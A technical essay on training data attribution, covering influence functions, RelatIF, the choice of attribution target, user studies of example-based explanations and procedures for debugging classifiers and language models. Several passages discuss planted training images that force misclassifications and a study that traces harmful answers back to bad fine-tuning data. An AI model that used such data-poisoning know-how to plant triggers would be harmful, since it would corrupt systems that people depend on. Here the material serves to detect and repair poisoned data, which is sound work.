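A second version limits the change in the model's losses instead of the change in its parameters. It divides the score by $\sqrt{S_{ii}}$, where $S_{ii}$ is the training example's influence on its own loss. Both versions keep the sign of the score, so neither turns a proponent into an opponent.

An influence score is the length of the parameter shift, times the length of the query gradient, times the cosine of the angle between them. RelatIF divides this score by the length of the shift. Since the query gradient is the same for every training example, RelatIF ranks examples by the cosine alone. For example, if the query gradient has length 1, an outlier that shifts the parameters by 10 with a cosine of 0.2 has an influence score of 2, and a typical example that shifts them by 1 with a cosine of 0.9 has a score of 0.9. The outlier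 has the higher influence score, but RelatIF ranks the typical example first.

RelatIF needs more computation than ordinary influence functions because its divisor requires a product with the inverse Hessian for every training example, not just each query. For larger models, Barshan and colleagues therefore compute the divisors in advance with a simplified Hessian.

### How RelatIF's examples differ

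Barshan and colleagues measured how often the same examples come up by finding the strongest proponents for 10,000 test images and counting the different training images among them. For each of these training images, they also recorded the probability that the model gave to the image's own label. They did this for a logistic regression trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and for a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

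| Data and method | Different images in first place | Different images in the top five | Mean probability, first place | Mean probability, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, influence functions | 2,704 | 4,984 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| MNIST, RelatIF with parameter limit | 8,582 | 29,317 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| MNIST, RelatIF with loss limit | 8,776 | 30,431 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, influence functions | 2,279 | 4,869 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
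| CIFAR-10, RelatIF with parameter limit | 8,264 | 26,381 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10, RelatIF with loss limit | 8,336 | 26,550 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

If no image were repeated, 10,000 different images would rank first and 50,000 would appear in the top five. On CIFAR-10, influence functions ranked each first-place image first for more than four queries on average. On MNIST, the model gave the first-place images' labels a mean probability of only 0.17, so it probably misclassified most of them. RelatIF mostly returned images that the model classified confidently.

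Typical images would be useless as explanations if they had no effect on the prediction, so Barshan and colleagues also retrained the MNIST model once for each of 100 random test images, leaving out that image's strongest proponent and keeping the same random seed.

| How they chose the removed image | Change in the test image's loss | Distance moved by the parameters | Overall change in the training losses |
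|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| RelatIF with parameter limit | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| RelatIF with loss limit | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

RelatIF's images had about four-fifths of the effect on the test image and about a tenth of the effect on the rest of the model. The difference in side effects is far larger than the standard errors, but the effects on the test image are much less certain, with standard errors between 0.0023 and 0.0028. The MNIST model classified 92% of its test images correctly, so these averages include few misclassified images.

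### The target and the normalisation are separate choices

RelatIF changes how training examples are scored, but you still have to choose which of the query's labels to attribute. Barshan and colleagues use it with the predicted label to explain why their model classified a truck as a car, but they could also have used it with "truck". The table below gives the plain scores and the cosines of the five training examples for both losses. As before, the calculations use the last layer without a Hessian, and all the feature vectors are identical and have length 1.

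| Training example | Loss on "dog", score | Loss on "dog", cosine | Loss on "cat", score | Loss on "cat", cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, an ordinary dog | 0.13 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.93 |
| B, an ordinary cat | −0.16 | −0.84 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| C, an ordinary horse | −0.03 | −0.24 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| D, a mislabelled cat | 0.47 | 0.99 | −0.83 | −0.97 |
| E, a dog-like horse | −0.18 | −0.54 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

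Changing the target replaces dogs with cats at the top of the list. D's score for "dog" is more than three times A's, but normalising puts A first, 1.00 to 0.99, because A's residual is exactly parallel to the query's gradient and D's is only nearly parallel. In a real dataset with thousands of ordinary dogs, many of them could rank above D.

This makes the explanation easier to read but makes it harder to find the mislabelled cat, the training example that did most to produce the wrong answer. Barshan and colleagues accept this tradeoff. They write that high-loss examples may be useful for debugging a model but can be unsatisfying for an end user, partly because unusual or misclassified examples don't inspire confidence in the model. That is a weak reason when the prediction is wrong, because a person should have less confidence in the answer "dog" if it depends heavily on a mislabelled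 cat. Barshan and colleagues suggest that a data scientist may want to see both lists, and that a large user study would help to compare the methods.

### A score without a label

Tailor and colleagues avoid choosing between the correct and predicted labels by attributing the model's uncertainty about the query. They score a training example or group of examples by how much this uncertainty would grow if the model were trained without it. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is larger when a probability distribution is more spread out.

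A trained network gives one fixed output per input, so its output has no spread to measure. Tailor and colleagues therefore replace the network with a linear approximation around its final parameters and treat the outputs as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. In this model, the dot product of two inputs' output gradients gives the covariance of their outputs before training. They also treat classification as regression with random noise in the labels. After training, leaving out one example raises the entropy at the query by

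$$\frac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{v_{iq}^2}{v_q\,(\sigma^2 - v_i)}\right)$$

where $v_q$ and $v_i$ are the variances of the output at the query and at the training example, $v_{iq}$ is their covariance, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. If leaving out an example raised the variance at the query from 0.20 to 0.22, its score would be half the logarithm of 1.1, or about 0.05.

In this kind of regression, the variances depend on the inputs and not on the labels, so the mislabelled cat D would get the same score with the label "cat" as with "dog", given the same trained network. The covariance is also squared, which removes the sign that would separate proponents from opponents. The score can be used to find photos that made the model more certain about inputs like the query, but not to tell which of them made the model answer "dog".

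The score is related to RelatIF. For a model with one output, a loss gradient is the residual times the output gradient. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients cancels the sizes of the residuals but not their signs, because lengths are always positive. Tailor and colleagues conclude from this cancellation that RelatIF doesn't depend on the label either, but in a two-class model, changing a training example's label reverses the sign of its residual and so turns a proponent into an opponent. With more than two classes, the label can also affect the size of the cosine. E's cosine with the photo is −0.54 when the photo's label is "dog" and 0.20 when it is "cat".

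The method still requires choosing a class, because a classifier has one output per class. Tailor and colleagues compute the gradients for the logit of the query's true class in two of their three experiments. At deployment the true class is usually unknown, so someone would have to choose differently, probably by using the predicted class.

One of these experiments tests the method on planted errors. Tailor and colleagues put a small pattern in the corner of 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and labeled them as the next class. The model then misclassified nearly all test images with the pattern. For each error, they checked how many of the 50 training images that caused it were in each method's top 50. Their score found all of them, plain feature similarity found 98.5%, an influence-function method found 5.8%, and TRAK found 0.9%.

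The comparison may not be entirely fair to influence functions and TRAK. Like the boxed pomegranates, the planted images have the label that the model wrongly predicts, so a signed method ranks them at the top only if it attributes that label. An unsigned score finds them whichever label is attributed. If Tailor and colleagues used the correct class as the target for influence functions and TRAK, as they did for their own gradients, that choice could partly explain the low figures.

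### A wrong answer can look well supported

The main objection to attributing the predicted label is that the list shows support for whatever label the model predicted. With a last-layer score, every training example labeled "dog" is either a proponent of "dog" or has no effect, so the app can fill the list with these examples whether or not the photo shows a dog.

The same is true of any other label. If we attribute the loss on "horse" for the cat photo, E scores 0.72, higher than any score for "dog", although the model gives "horse" a probability of only 0.1. Normalising doesn't help. The highest cosines are 1.00 for "dog", 0.98 for "cat" and 0.99 for "horse", so each answer would come with an equally convincing example. A person has to judge the answer by how much the example pictures resemble the photo.

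Seeing similar training images can make people slightly more accepting of a model's mistakes. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) reports two experiments with 349 people in total, who saw handwritten digits with the model's classifications and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each classification was correct. One group also saw the three most similar training images with their labels, while the other saw three unrelated digits. When the model had misread a 6 as a 0, for instance, the first group would see zeros that looked like sixes. For wrong classifications, the average rating was 1.82 with similar images and 1.62 without them in the first experiment, and 1.40 and 1.24 in the second. Ratings of correct classifications barely differed between the groups.

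These differences are statistically significant but small, and both groups still rated the errors as clearly wrong. However, the participants could read the digits themselves, and someone who can't tell the classes apart is less protected against accepting a wrong prediction.

*PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a harder test, with 200 bird species that often look alike. Sixty non-experts each judged whether a model had identified the bird correctly in 30 images, drawn from a pool in which half the predictions were wrong. A group of 33 saw the five training images of the predicted species that were most similar to the query. They accepted 91% of the correct predictions but rejected only 22% of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was 54.55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

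Other studies are more favourable to examples. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports an exploratory analysis of two prediction tasks with a model that was right 62.5% of the time. People who saw examples did better than either people alone or the model alone. When the model was wrong, they were about as accurate as people without its help. Explanations that highlight input features did worse, because people relied on the model more whether it was right or wrong.

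*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people relied on the model more appropriately when shown examples than when shown highlighted features. But compared with people who saw the model's suggestions without examples, they were worse at relying on their own judgement when they should have. The paper concludes that good examples can deceive, and it cites earlier work in which domain experts were especially easy to mislead with correct examples for a wrong recommendation.

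None of these results directly tests a choice of attribution target. Ford and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both showed people nearest neighbours, and attribution scores can choose quite different images. On CIFAR-10, at most 5.6% of RelatIF's top images were also among the test image's nearest neighbours. A normalised last-layer score without a Hessian gives results closer to nearest neighbours. This score is the product of two cosines, one for the logit gradients and one for the features. The logit-gradient cosine is often high for training examples with the predicted label, so the top-scoring examples are much like the predicted class's nearest neighbours by features. The bird results are therefore a reason for caution about showing people the top examples by this score.

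### Showing the alternatives as well

The other 27 people in the bird study saw one similar training image from each of the model's five most probable species. They rejected 49% of the wrong predictions instead of 22%, and their overall accuracy rose from 54.55% to 64.58%. But they accepted only 80% of the correct predictions, down from 91%. Seeing other species made them doubt the model more, whether its prediction was right or wrong.

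The better display depends on how often the model is wrong. The study used equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions, but the model's actual accuracy was 88.59%. If people behaved the same way at that accuracy, those who saw only the predicted species would make the right decision about 83% of the time, and those who saw five species about 76%. On these figures, showing five species leads to more right decisions only if the model is wrong more than about 29% of the time. At lower error rates, it may still be the better choice if accepting a wrong prediction does much more harm than rejecting a correct one.

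An earlier study used QuickDraw, a website where a model tries to recognise people's drawings. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, showed 1,150 users either "normative" or "comparative" examples from the training set. One explanation, reproduced as a design example in Microsoft's *Image recognition*, showed drawings that had taught the model what an avocado looks like. When the model failed to recognise a drawing, people who saw normative examples felt they understood the model better and thought it more capable. Comparative examples didn't always improve people's opinion of the model, possibly because they exposed its limitations. The study measured people's impressions, not whether they judged the model accurately. Thinking a model more capable just after it has failed could be false reassurance.

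The simplest way to show alternatives with attribution scores is to include the opponents of the predicted label. For the cat photo, the strongest opponents are the dog-like horse and the ordinary cat, and normalising the scores puts the cat first. Someone who sees a similar-looking cat among the opponents has a reason to doubt the prediction, and the app can show that cat without knowing the correct label.

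Opponents can be informative even when the model's answer is right. Liu and Pruthi applied TracIn to a model that parses requests to Google Assistant. For the request "disable my alarm", the top opponent was "disable my timer". Both requests were made while an alarm was active, which they took as a sign that users often mix up the two words. Most people would understand from such a pair where the model could go wrong.

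Attributing the margin is more specific than listing opponents because it shows why the model preferred one class to another. The app can compute the margin as the dog logit minus the logit of the second most probable class, without knowing the correct label. For the cat photo, the second class is "cat", so this is the margin between the predicted and true classes. The mislabelled cat is the margin's strongest proponent, and the ordinary cat is its strongest opponent.

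This works only if the correct class comes second. In the earlier case where the model gave dog 0.34, fox 0.33, wolf 0.32 and cat 0.01, the margin would compare dogs with foxes, and nothing on the screen would suggest a cat. Showing one example from each of the most probable classes, as in the bird study, includes the correct class more often. In that study, the correct species was among the model's ten most probable for 98.63% of the test images. But ten pictures are a lot to compare, and Nguyen and colleagues showed people only five to keep the explanations readable.

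## Which target suits finding and fixing the cause of an error?

The person who uploaded the cat photo wanted to know where the answer "dog" came from. The app's developer knows that the photo shows a cat and wants the next version of the model to classify it correctly. The developer's target should therefore include the correct class, which leaves the true-label loss and the predicted-versus-true margin.

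With either target, the opponents are the training examples that pushed the model away from "cat", so they are the ones to consider relabeling or removing. The proponents pushed it toward "cat", so they show what kind of photo to collect more of. The predicted-label loss is a poorer guide to what to collect. Its strongest opponent among the five training examples was the dog-like horse, so a developer who collected more examples like it would add horse photos.

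Koh and Liang found some direct evidence that scores for the true-label loss are accurate on misclassified inputs, at least for small models. They picked a handwritten digit that a logistic regression had got wrong, took the 500 training digits with the largest scores, and retrained without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in the loss matched closely. For a small convolutional network and 100 training digits, the correlation was 0.86, but they restarted training from the finished model instead of from scratch, which makes the changes easier to predict.

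### One rival or several

Like the log-odds of "cat", the true-label loss compares "cat" with a weighted average of all the wrong classes, where each class's weight is its share of the total probability the model gives them. For the photo, the weights are 86% for dog and 14% for horse. The margin compares "cat" with dog only.

When one class holds nearly all the probability on wrong classes, as here, I expect most developers to find the margin more convenient, because it has a known threshold for fixing the error. The photo's margin is 0.69, and the model's answer changes to "cat" when the margin drops below zero. The loss has no single threshold. With three classes, a loss under 0.69 guarantees that the model answers "cat" and a loss over 1.10 guarantees that it doesn't, but in between the result depends on how dog and horse split the remaining probability.

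The loss is the better target when several wrong classes share the probability. In the earlier example with dog 0.34, fox 0.33, wolf 0.32 and cat 0.01, dog holds only 34% of the wrong probability. Lowering the dog logit by 0.05 would improve the margin but change the prediction to fox, while the cat logit would have to rise by about 3.5 for the model to predict cat. There is no established cut-off between the two situations, but the top few probabilities are usually enough to tell them apart.

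### A procedure

The early steps here need little work, and they sometimes make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Check that the query's own label is right.
2. Retrain on the unchanged data with several random seeds to see how often the error comes back.
3. Compute scores for the margin or the true-label loss, with the rival class fixed, and look at the strongest opponents and proponents next to their training labels. Keep the training examples that the model misclassifies, because a filter that drops them would also drop the mislabelled cat.
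4. Decide whether the opponents have wrong labels, whether they have correct labels but come from a confusable class, or whether "cat" simply has little support.
5. Change the data, retrain with the same seeds, and retrain once more with the same change applied to an equal number of random examples.
6. Compare the results on the query, on other inputs like it, and on each class as a whole.

### The query's own label

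A wrong label on the query swaps the proponents and opponents in the list. If the photo labeled "cat" actually shows a dog, the true-label loss still marks the ordinary dog as an opponent, with a score of −0.22, and the ordinary cat as the top proponent. A developer who trusted the list would delete good dog photos until the model learned to classify a dog as a cat.

Test examples with wrong labels make up a larger share of a model's apparent errors than of the test set. Suppose 2% of the labels in a test set of 1,000 photos are wrong and the model misclassifies 5% of photos. It makes about 49 real errors on the 980 correctly labeled photos. It also classifies about 19 of the 20 mislabeled photos correctly, but the test counts these as errors. About 19 of the roughly 70 apparent errors are therefore correct predictions, and this share rises as the model improves.

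Looking at the photo is usually enough to see whether its label is wrong. Where the classes are hard to tell apart, as with medical images or bird species, the attribution list can help. If the opponents resemble the query much more than the proponents do, the label is worth checking. This is only a hint, since a correctly labeled cat that looks like a dog would produce the same list.

### Opponents with wrong labels

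The simplest cause to fix is a handful of strong opponents with wrong labels, like the cat labeled "dog". The developer can remove that example or relabel it "cat", and the last-layer calculation gives the effect of each change. A training step on the mislabeled example raises the photo's margin by 1.3. Without that step, the margin would be 0.69 − 1.3 = −0.61, and the model would predict "cat". Relabeling the example would lower the margin by a further 0.7, for a total reduction of 2.0.

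But relabeling *any* dog photo as "cat" lowers the margin by 2.0 if its features are as similar to the query's as the mislabelled cat's are. The training gradient depends on the label only through the vector $e_y$, so changing the label from dog to cat changes the residual by $e_{\text{dog}} - e_{\text{cat}}$ whatever the model predicts for the picture. Wrongly relabeling an ordinary dog therefore lowers the margin as much as correcting the mislabelled cat, while removing that dog lowers it by only 0.35. A removal score is large when the model disagrees with the training label, but a relabeling score doesn't depend on that disagreement, so it can't distinguish a correction from a new error. It seems better to rank examples by the effect of removal and then inspect each one to decide whether its label is wrong.

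Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, rank training examples by the effect of relabeling them. Their target is the predicted probability in two-class problems. In one test they flipped 1,000 of the 9,632 labels in a hate-speech dataset, then traced misclassified test sentences and showed two successes. The model had classified a harmless sentence about people who pay wages as hate speech, and relabeling a single training example, the text "Worker.", would have corrected it. For a sentence about heroism, the example to relabel was "TRUTH NO LIE." Both training examples had flipped labels. Two chosen cases don't establish how often the method finds flipped labels, and in the second case the test sentence and the training text have little in common.

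Their other test used more data. They gave 40% of the records in a loan dataset a made-up "tag X" and the rest "tag Y", then relabeled 90% of the creditworthy "tag X" applicants as defaulters. For misclassified applicants with tag X, on average 60% of the records flagged for relabeling came from this biased group, against 23% for those with tag Y. The difference is in the right direction, but the 60% should be compared with the biased group's share of the training set, which could be as high as 36%.

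A developer who suspects bad labels but has no particular error to trace can use each training example's own loss as the target, as Koh and Liang do. The score then estimates how much worse the model would do on an example without training on it. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a spam dataset of 4,147 emails and simulated a person checking emails in order of this score. This repaired the data faster than starting with the highest training loss or checking at random.

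### Opponents with correct labels

Often the opponents are ordinary members of a class that is easy to confuse with the right one. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, describe two misclassified inputs that could each have been corrected by removing one training example. In the first, the model classified a positive film review as negative, and the example to remove was a negative review. Both reviews mentioned sex and drugs. In the second, an essay about a brave cyclist deserved an "A" but didn't get one, and the example to remove was a lower-graded essay about the mood of a memoir.

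They suggest that the student could use this to contest the grade by arguing that the memoir essay has nothing to do with the cyclist essay. That is a reasonable complaint about the model but a much weaker diagnosis of the error, because nothing suggests that the memoir essay had the wrong grade or that the negative review was mislabeled. They caution that the method finds training examples with a large effect, and that a person has to judge whether those examples are faulty.

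Removing correctly labeled opponents usually replaces one error with another. Two ordinary dogs like the one in the running case together raise the photo's margin by 0.70, so deleting both would bring it barely below zero and change the answer to "cat". But a dog photo with the same features as the cat photo has the same logits, so its answer would also change to "cat". No adjustment to the last layer can separate two photos to which the earlier layers give the same features. More training photos of cats that look like this one might help, as might a model whose features capture the difference.

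One safeguard is to compute a second score for each opponent, using the average true-label loss over a held-out set as the target. This takes only one more query gradient, because the gradients for the held-out examples can be averaged into one. An example that opposes the cat photo but supports the held-out set should probably stay in the training set.

Some opponents may carry the correct class's label. This can't happen with last-layer scores when the features are non-negative, but it can with influence functions that use the Hessian. In Koh and Liang's model for telling 1s from 7s, many of the training images that hurt the prediction on a test image of a 7 were also 7s. Their features differed so much from the test image's that training on them made the model less likely to classify it as a 7. These images are unusual but correctly labeled, and deleting them would leave the model able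 to recognize a narrower range of 7s.

### Data that isn't there

The hospital case from the first section is partly a success for attribution. Koh and Liang first tried the common practice of inspecting the model's weights, but 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the indicator for being a child. The influence scores then identified the four children in the training set. A further calculation, estimating how the loss would respond to changes in a training record's features, showed that the child indicator contributed much of their influence.

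But all four children had correct labels. Removing the other 20 had raised the share of children who returned to hospital from 12.5% to 75%. The errors came from those 20 missing records, which can't be scored because they aren't in the training set. Deleting the three strong opponents would leave only one child in the training data. The proper repair is to put the 20 back. Koh and Liang knew this because they had removed them, but they don't report a repair.

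Someone without that knowledge would have to work out the cause from the list. The very high scores came from a group with only four members, and the only strong proponent of the right answer was the one child who had stayed out of hospital, so the data to collect are records of more children who were not readmitted. In other cases, data are missing when even the best proponents score low or look unlike the query, as with the microphones of a different style that supported the misclassified microphone. To judge whether scores are low, one can compare them with the scores of proponents for a correctly classified input from the same class.

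### How many examples would flip the prediction?

Several methods go beyond ranking and look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal or relabeling would change the model's prediction. Yang, Jain and Wallace estimate how much removing each example would change the predicted probability, then add up the changes, starting with the largest, until the total is enough to move the probability across the threshold, normally 0.5. A refined version updates the model's parameters as if those examples were gone, recomputes the estimates, and tries to shrink the set. They use it only on logistic regression, where influence functions are well behaved.

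Ilyas, Park and colleagues (*Datamodels*, 2022) do the same for image classifiers. They define an image's data support as the smallest set of training examples whose removal makes models misclassify the image on average. To search for this set, they use datamodels, fitted on CIFAR-10, instead of influence functions.

| Work | Target | Change | Size of the set | Result after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
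| Yang, Jain and Wallace | Predicted probability, two classes | Removal | Average of 134 to 569 examples, out of 6,920 to 18,000 | Prediction flipped for 8% to 91% of test inputs, depending on the dataset |
| Yang, Xu and Yu | Predicted probability, two classes | Relabeling | Often under 2% of the training set | Prediction flipped for 39% to 87% of test inputs |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit | Removal | 250 images or fewer, out of 50,000, for about half the test images | Misclassification confirmed for over 90% of 300 test images |

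The averages in the first row cover only inputs for which the algorithm found a set. The low figure of 8% comes from the essays, where it seldom found one. (The introduction of *Datamodels* puts the third row's figure at under 200 images instead of 250.)

The probability, loss and log-odds of one class rank the examples in the same order, but the choice among them affects how many examples the algorithm selects. Suppose that a model is wrong with probability 0.99. The slope of the probability with respect to the log-odds is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, so by a first-order estimate the log-odds must change by about 49 to bring the probability down to 0.5. The change actually needed is 4.6. The algorithm would therefore pick far too many examples, or run out of them and report failure. At a probability of 0.6, the estimated and true changes are 0.42 and 0.41, so the problem disappears. Adding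 up changes in the log-odds, or in the margin when there are more classes, avoids it. The error in the first-order estimate may partly explain why the refined version, which recomputes the scores along the way, finds much smaller sets.

Tracing an error to a few dozen training images isn't evidence that faults in those images caused it, because correct predictions can depend on equally few. Ilyas and colleagues studied ordinary test images, most of which the model gets right. For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 training images was enough to make the prediction wrong. Mislabelling 35 chosen training images was enough for half of the test images.

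The size of the set also depends on the scoring method. The best alternative tested, from a group including influence functions and TracIn, needed over 600 removals to flip the same fifth of the predictions. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (2024) introduces SOURCE, which follows the course of training through a few checkpoints. According to the paper, SOURCE beats earlier methods at finding training points whose removal flips some test predictions. The smallest set needn't be unique. Yang, Jain and Wallace point out that several sets might each flip the same prediction, and that the random seed may affect which one is found.

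### Does the error go away after retraining?

Retraining tests the hypothesis that attribution produces, but the result can mislead when the error is partly due to chance. If models trained on the unchanged data misclassify the photo half the time, five new models will all get it right by luck about 3% of the time. If they misclassify it one time in five, that happens 33% of the time, so five correct answers after the change are weak evidence that it worked. This is the reason for step 2 of the procedure. Comparing the average margin before and after the change is more sensitive than counting correct answers. Methods like MAGIC can predict the result for one fixed training run, but a repair that works only for that run is of little use to the developer.

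Success on the query alone is weak evidence even when it is repeatable, because the developer chose the change to produce it. Koh and Liang retrained only the top layer of a network to tell dogs from fish, using 1,800 training images. The network classified 591 test images correctly, and for 57% of them they could reverse the answer by altering a single training image too slightly for a person to see. By altering ten training images, they could reverse all but one. A fairer test is accuracy on other cats of the same kind that weren't used to choose the change, together with accuracy on dogs.

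The random control matters too. In a July 2026 post on the AI Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee describe fine-tuning a language model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations. The bad advice made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions in 18.72% of cases. Removing 6,000 examples at random reduced this to 13.94%. Removing the 6,000 with the highest scores from EK-FAC, an approximation to influence functions for large models, reduced it to 12.15%. Without the random control, the EK-FAC result would look like a modest success for attribution, but random removal produced most of the same drop.

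In the same test, another language model that read and rated the training examples found 97% of the bad ones, and the harmful answers disappeared. EK-FAC found 71%. Once a developer has learned from attribution what kind of example is causing trouble, searching the data for that kind directly may work better than continuing to delete the top-ranked examples.

### Rewriting examples instead of removing them

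Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* whether influential examples are poor places to intervene or deletion is a poor intervention. Their target resembles the true-label loss but covers a behaviour instead of one error. They wrote 300 questions that have no good answer, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world, each with a reply that declines to answer. The target is the average log-probability of those replies, so its proponents are training examples that make the model more likely to decline.

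They scored the fine-tuning data of four small open models and took the 2.5% at each end of the ranking. They then deleted those examples, doubled their weight, or kept the question and replaced the answer, and retrained each time with the data in the same order. Deleting and doubling had erratic effects on how often the models declined to answer, sometimes in the opposite direction from the prediction, and often no better than doing the same to random examples. Replacing the answers with refusals worked much better:

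| Model | Unchanged | Random examples rewritten | Top proponents rewritten | Top opponents rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 0.35 (0.66) | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.43 (0.63) | 0.49 (0.62) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.48 (0.75) | 0.48 (0.67) | 0.56 (0.69) | 0.63 (0.64) |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.42 (0.73) | 0.47 (0.72) | 0.63 (0.66) | 0.49 (0.72) |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.47 (0.77) | 0.50 (0.73) | 0.60 (0.71) | 0.63 (0.68) |

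The first number in each cell is recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines to answer. The number in brackets is precision, the share of its refusals that are appropriate. Influence functions have a clear advantage over random selection in most rows, though for Gemma3-4B it almost vanishes when the opponents are rewritten. On OLMo2-1B, influence functions also chose better examples to rewrite than TRAK, training loss and several simpler rules.

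Rewriting an answer is the language-model version of relabeling, and it has the same weakness as a diagnosis. Luo and colleagues replaced the answer of every selected example, whether or not the original was wrong. The new answers push the model strongly towards refusing, just as labeling an ordinary dog "cat" pushes a classifier towards "cat". The improvement shows that influence scores find examples where changing the answer has a large effect on the model's behaviour. It doesn't show that the old answers caused the failure, a distinction Luo and colleagues also make. Finding such examples may be enough for a developer who only wants different behaviour.

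The changes lowered precision wherever they raised recall most. When Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on refusals of dangerous requests, rewriting the top proponents raised OLMo2-7B's score on one set of harmful prompts from 0.79 to 0.88, while rewriting random examples gave 0.80. But the score on XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses harmless requests, fell from 0.52 to 0.25. Luo and colleagues suspect that their set of target questions was too broad.

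Rewriting doesn't always work, either. Rosser and Lee removed the bold formatting from the fine-tuning data of an OLMo 3 model, but the model still used bold as often as before. They suspect it had learned to do this in an earlier stage of training. If so, the examples that taught the behaviour were outside the data under study, as in the hospital case. The result is unsettled, though, because one reader who attempted a quick replication reported that removing bold from the right part of the data did help.

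### Where the true-label loss is the wrong choice

Debugging does not always call for the true-label loss. With two classes, choosing it over the predicted label makes no difference, because the true-label list is the predicted-label list in reverse. The true-label loss is harmful when the query is mislabelled, and with many classes it can hide the cause of the model's particular mistake.

The training set might contain an image planted to make the model predict "dog" for the earlier photo, whose probability is split almost equally among dog, fox and wolf. The planted image is labeled "dog", and the model gives it dog 0.4, fox 0.3, wolf 0.29 and cat 0.01. Its last-layer score is 0.59 for the predicted-label loss and 0.61 for the margin, so both targets place it among the strong influences. Its score for the true-label loss is only −0.02, because training on it moves the photo's probability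 from fox and wolf to dog and barely changes the probability of "cat", the true label.

The true-label loss misses the planted image, and whether that is a defect depends on what the developer wants. If they want the model to predict "cat", it isn't a defect, because removing the image would mostly change the prediction from "dog" to "fox". If someone has tampered with the data, or if calling a cat a dog does more damage than calling it a fox, the developer needs to find the planted image, and either the predicted-label loss or the margin will find it.

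## When a language model answers wrongly, should the wrong answer or the right one be attributed?

Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia, and it writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney." Attribution can start from the loss on this answer, which corresponds to a classifier's predicted-label loss, or from the loss on a reference answer, "The capital of Australia is Canberra," which corresponds to the true-label loss.

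A language model predicts one token at a time, so the loss on an answer is a sum. With $x$ for the prompt and $a_t$ for the answer's token number $t$,

$$L(a) = -\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

An answer's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole answer. Suppose each city is a single token. The model gives "The" a probability of 0.4 and the words between it and the city almost 1, then gives "Sydney" 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.3. The loss is 0.92 + 0.51 = 1.43 for the generated answer and 0.92 + 1.20 = 2.12 for the reference answer. The losses differ by 0.69, the same margin as for the cat photo.

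### Shared words cancel in the difference

The text before the disputed word is identical in both answers, so their summed losses have the same terms up to that word. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels those terms and their gradients exactly.

The subtraction matters most when the model gives its wrong answer a high probability. A model mostly generates words it gives a high probability, so generated text usually has a low loss and small gradients. For a classifier's single prediction, this saturation only rescales the scores. In a sum over words, it changes how much each word contributes to the scores. For a word with probability $p$, the loss gradient with respect to the logits has a length between $1-p$ and about 1.41 times that. If the model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.95, the length for "Sydney" would be at most 0.07, compared with at least 0.6 for "The". Most of the query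 gradient would then probably come from the first word, and the top proponents might be texts that merely begin sentences the same way.

The reference answer doesn't have this problem. "Canberra" can have a probability of at most 0.05, so the gradient for that word has a length of at least 0.95. In the difference between the two losses, the contribution of the shared opening words cancels, and the gradient at the disputed word is 1 for "Sydney" and −1 for "Canberra", however sure the model is.

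Words that both answers share after the mistake cancel only roughly in the difference, because the model predicts them from different preceding text. The remainder is small if the reference answer copies the model's wording and changes only the mistake. If someone writes the reference independently, the difference also reflects style and length, and the list of training examples may too.

### Many right answers, and facts the model never saw

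The cat photo has one correct label, but "Canberra", "It's Canberra." and "The capital is Canberra." are all correct answers. A training example can raise the probability of one of them by lowering that of another, without making "Sydney" any less likely.

Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022) argue for this reason in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* that lowering the probability of the wrong output doesn't ensure a correct one. They consider the problem unimportant for classifiers with few classes, where raising the probability of the correct class must lower that of the wrong one. But even when a model has many possible outputs, the two lists can be nearly reversed, as with the photos, if "Sydney" and "Canberra" hold almost all the probability.

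The training data may also never state that Canberra is Australia's capital. Attribution methods would still rank the training examples, so the loss on "Canberra" would still have top proponents. These could be texts that make the word "Canberra" more likely in general, such as weather reports.

### Fact-tracing studies mostly start from the right answer

Fact tracing is the search for the training texts that taught a language model a fact. An early study, *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022), fine-tuned mT5, a model with 580 million parameters, on Wikipedia sentences with a name blanked out. A typical query was "Mishal Husain works for ___", and the attribution target was the model's loss on the true answer, "BBC".

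The study's main results cover only the queries that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. The reason for this filter is that a model that already knew a fact would have almost no gradient for it during fine-tuning. But the generated answer and the true answer are then the same for every query, so the study can't show which is the better one to attribute when the model is wrong. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was 47%, so the filter left out many errors.

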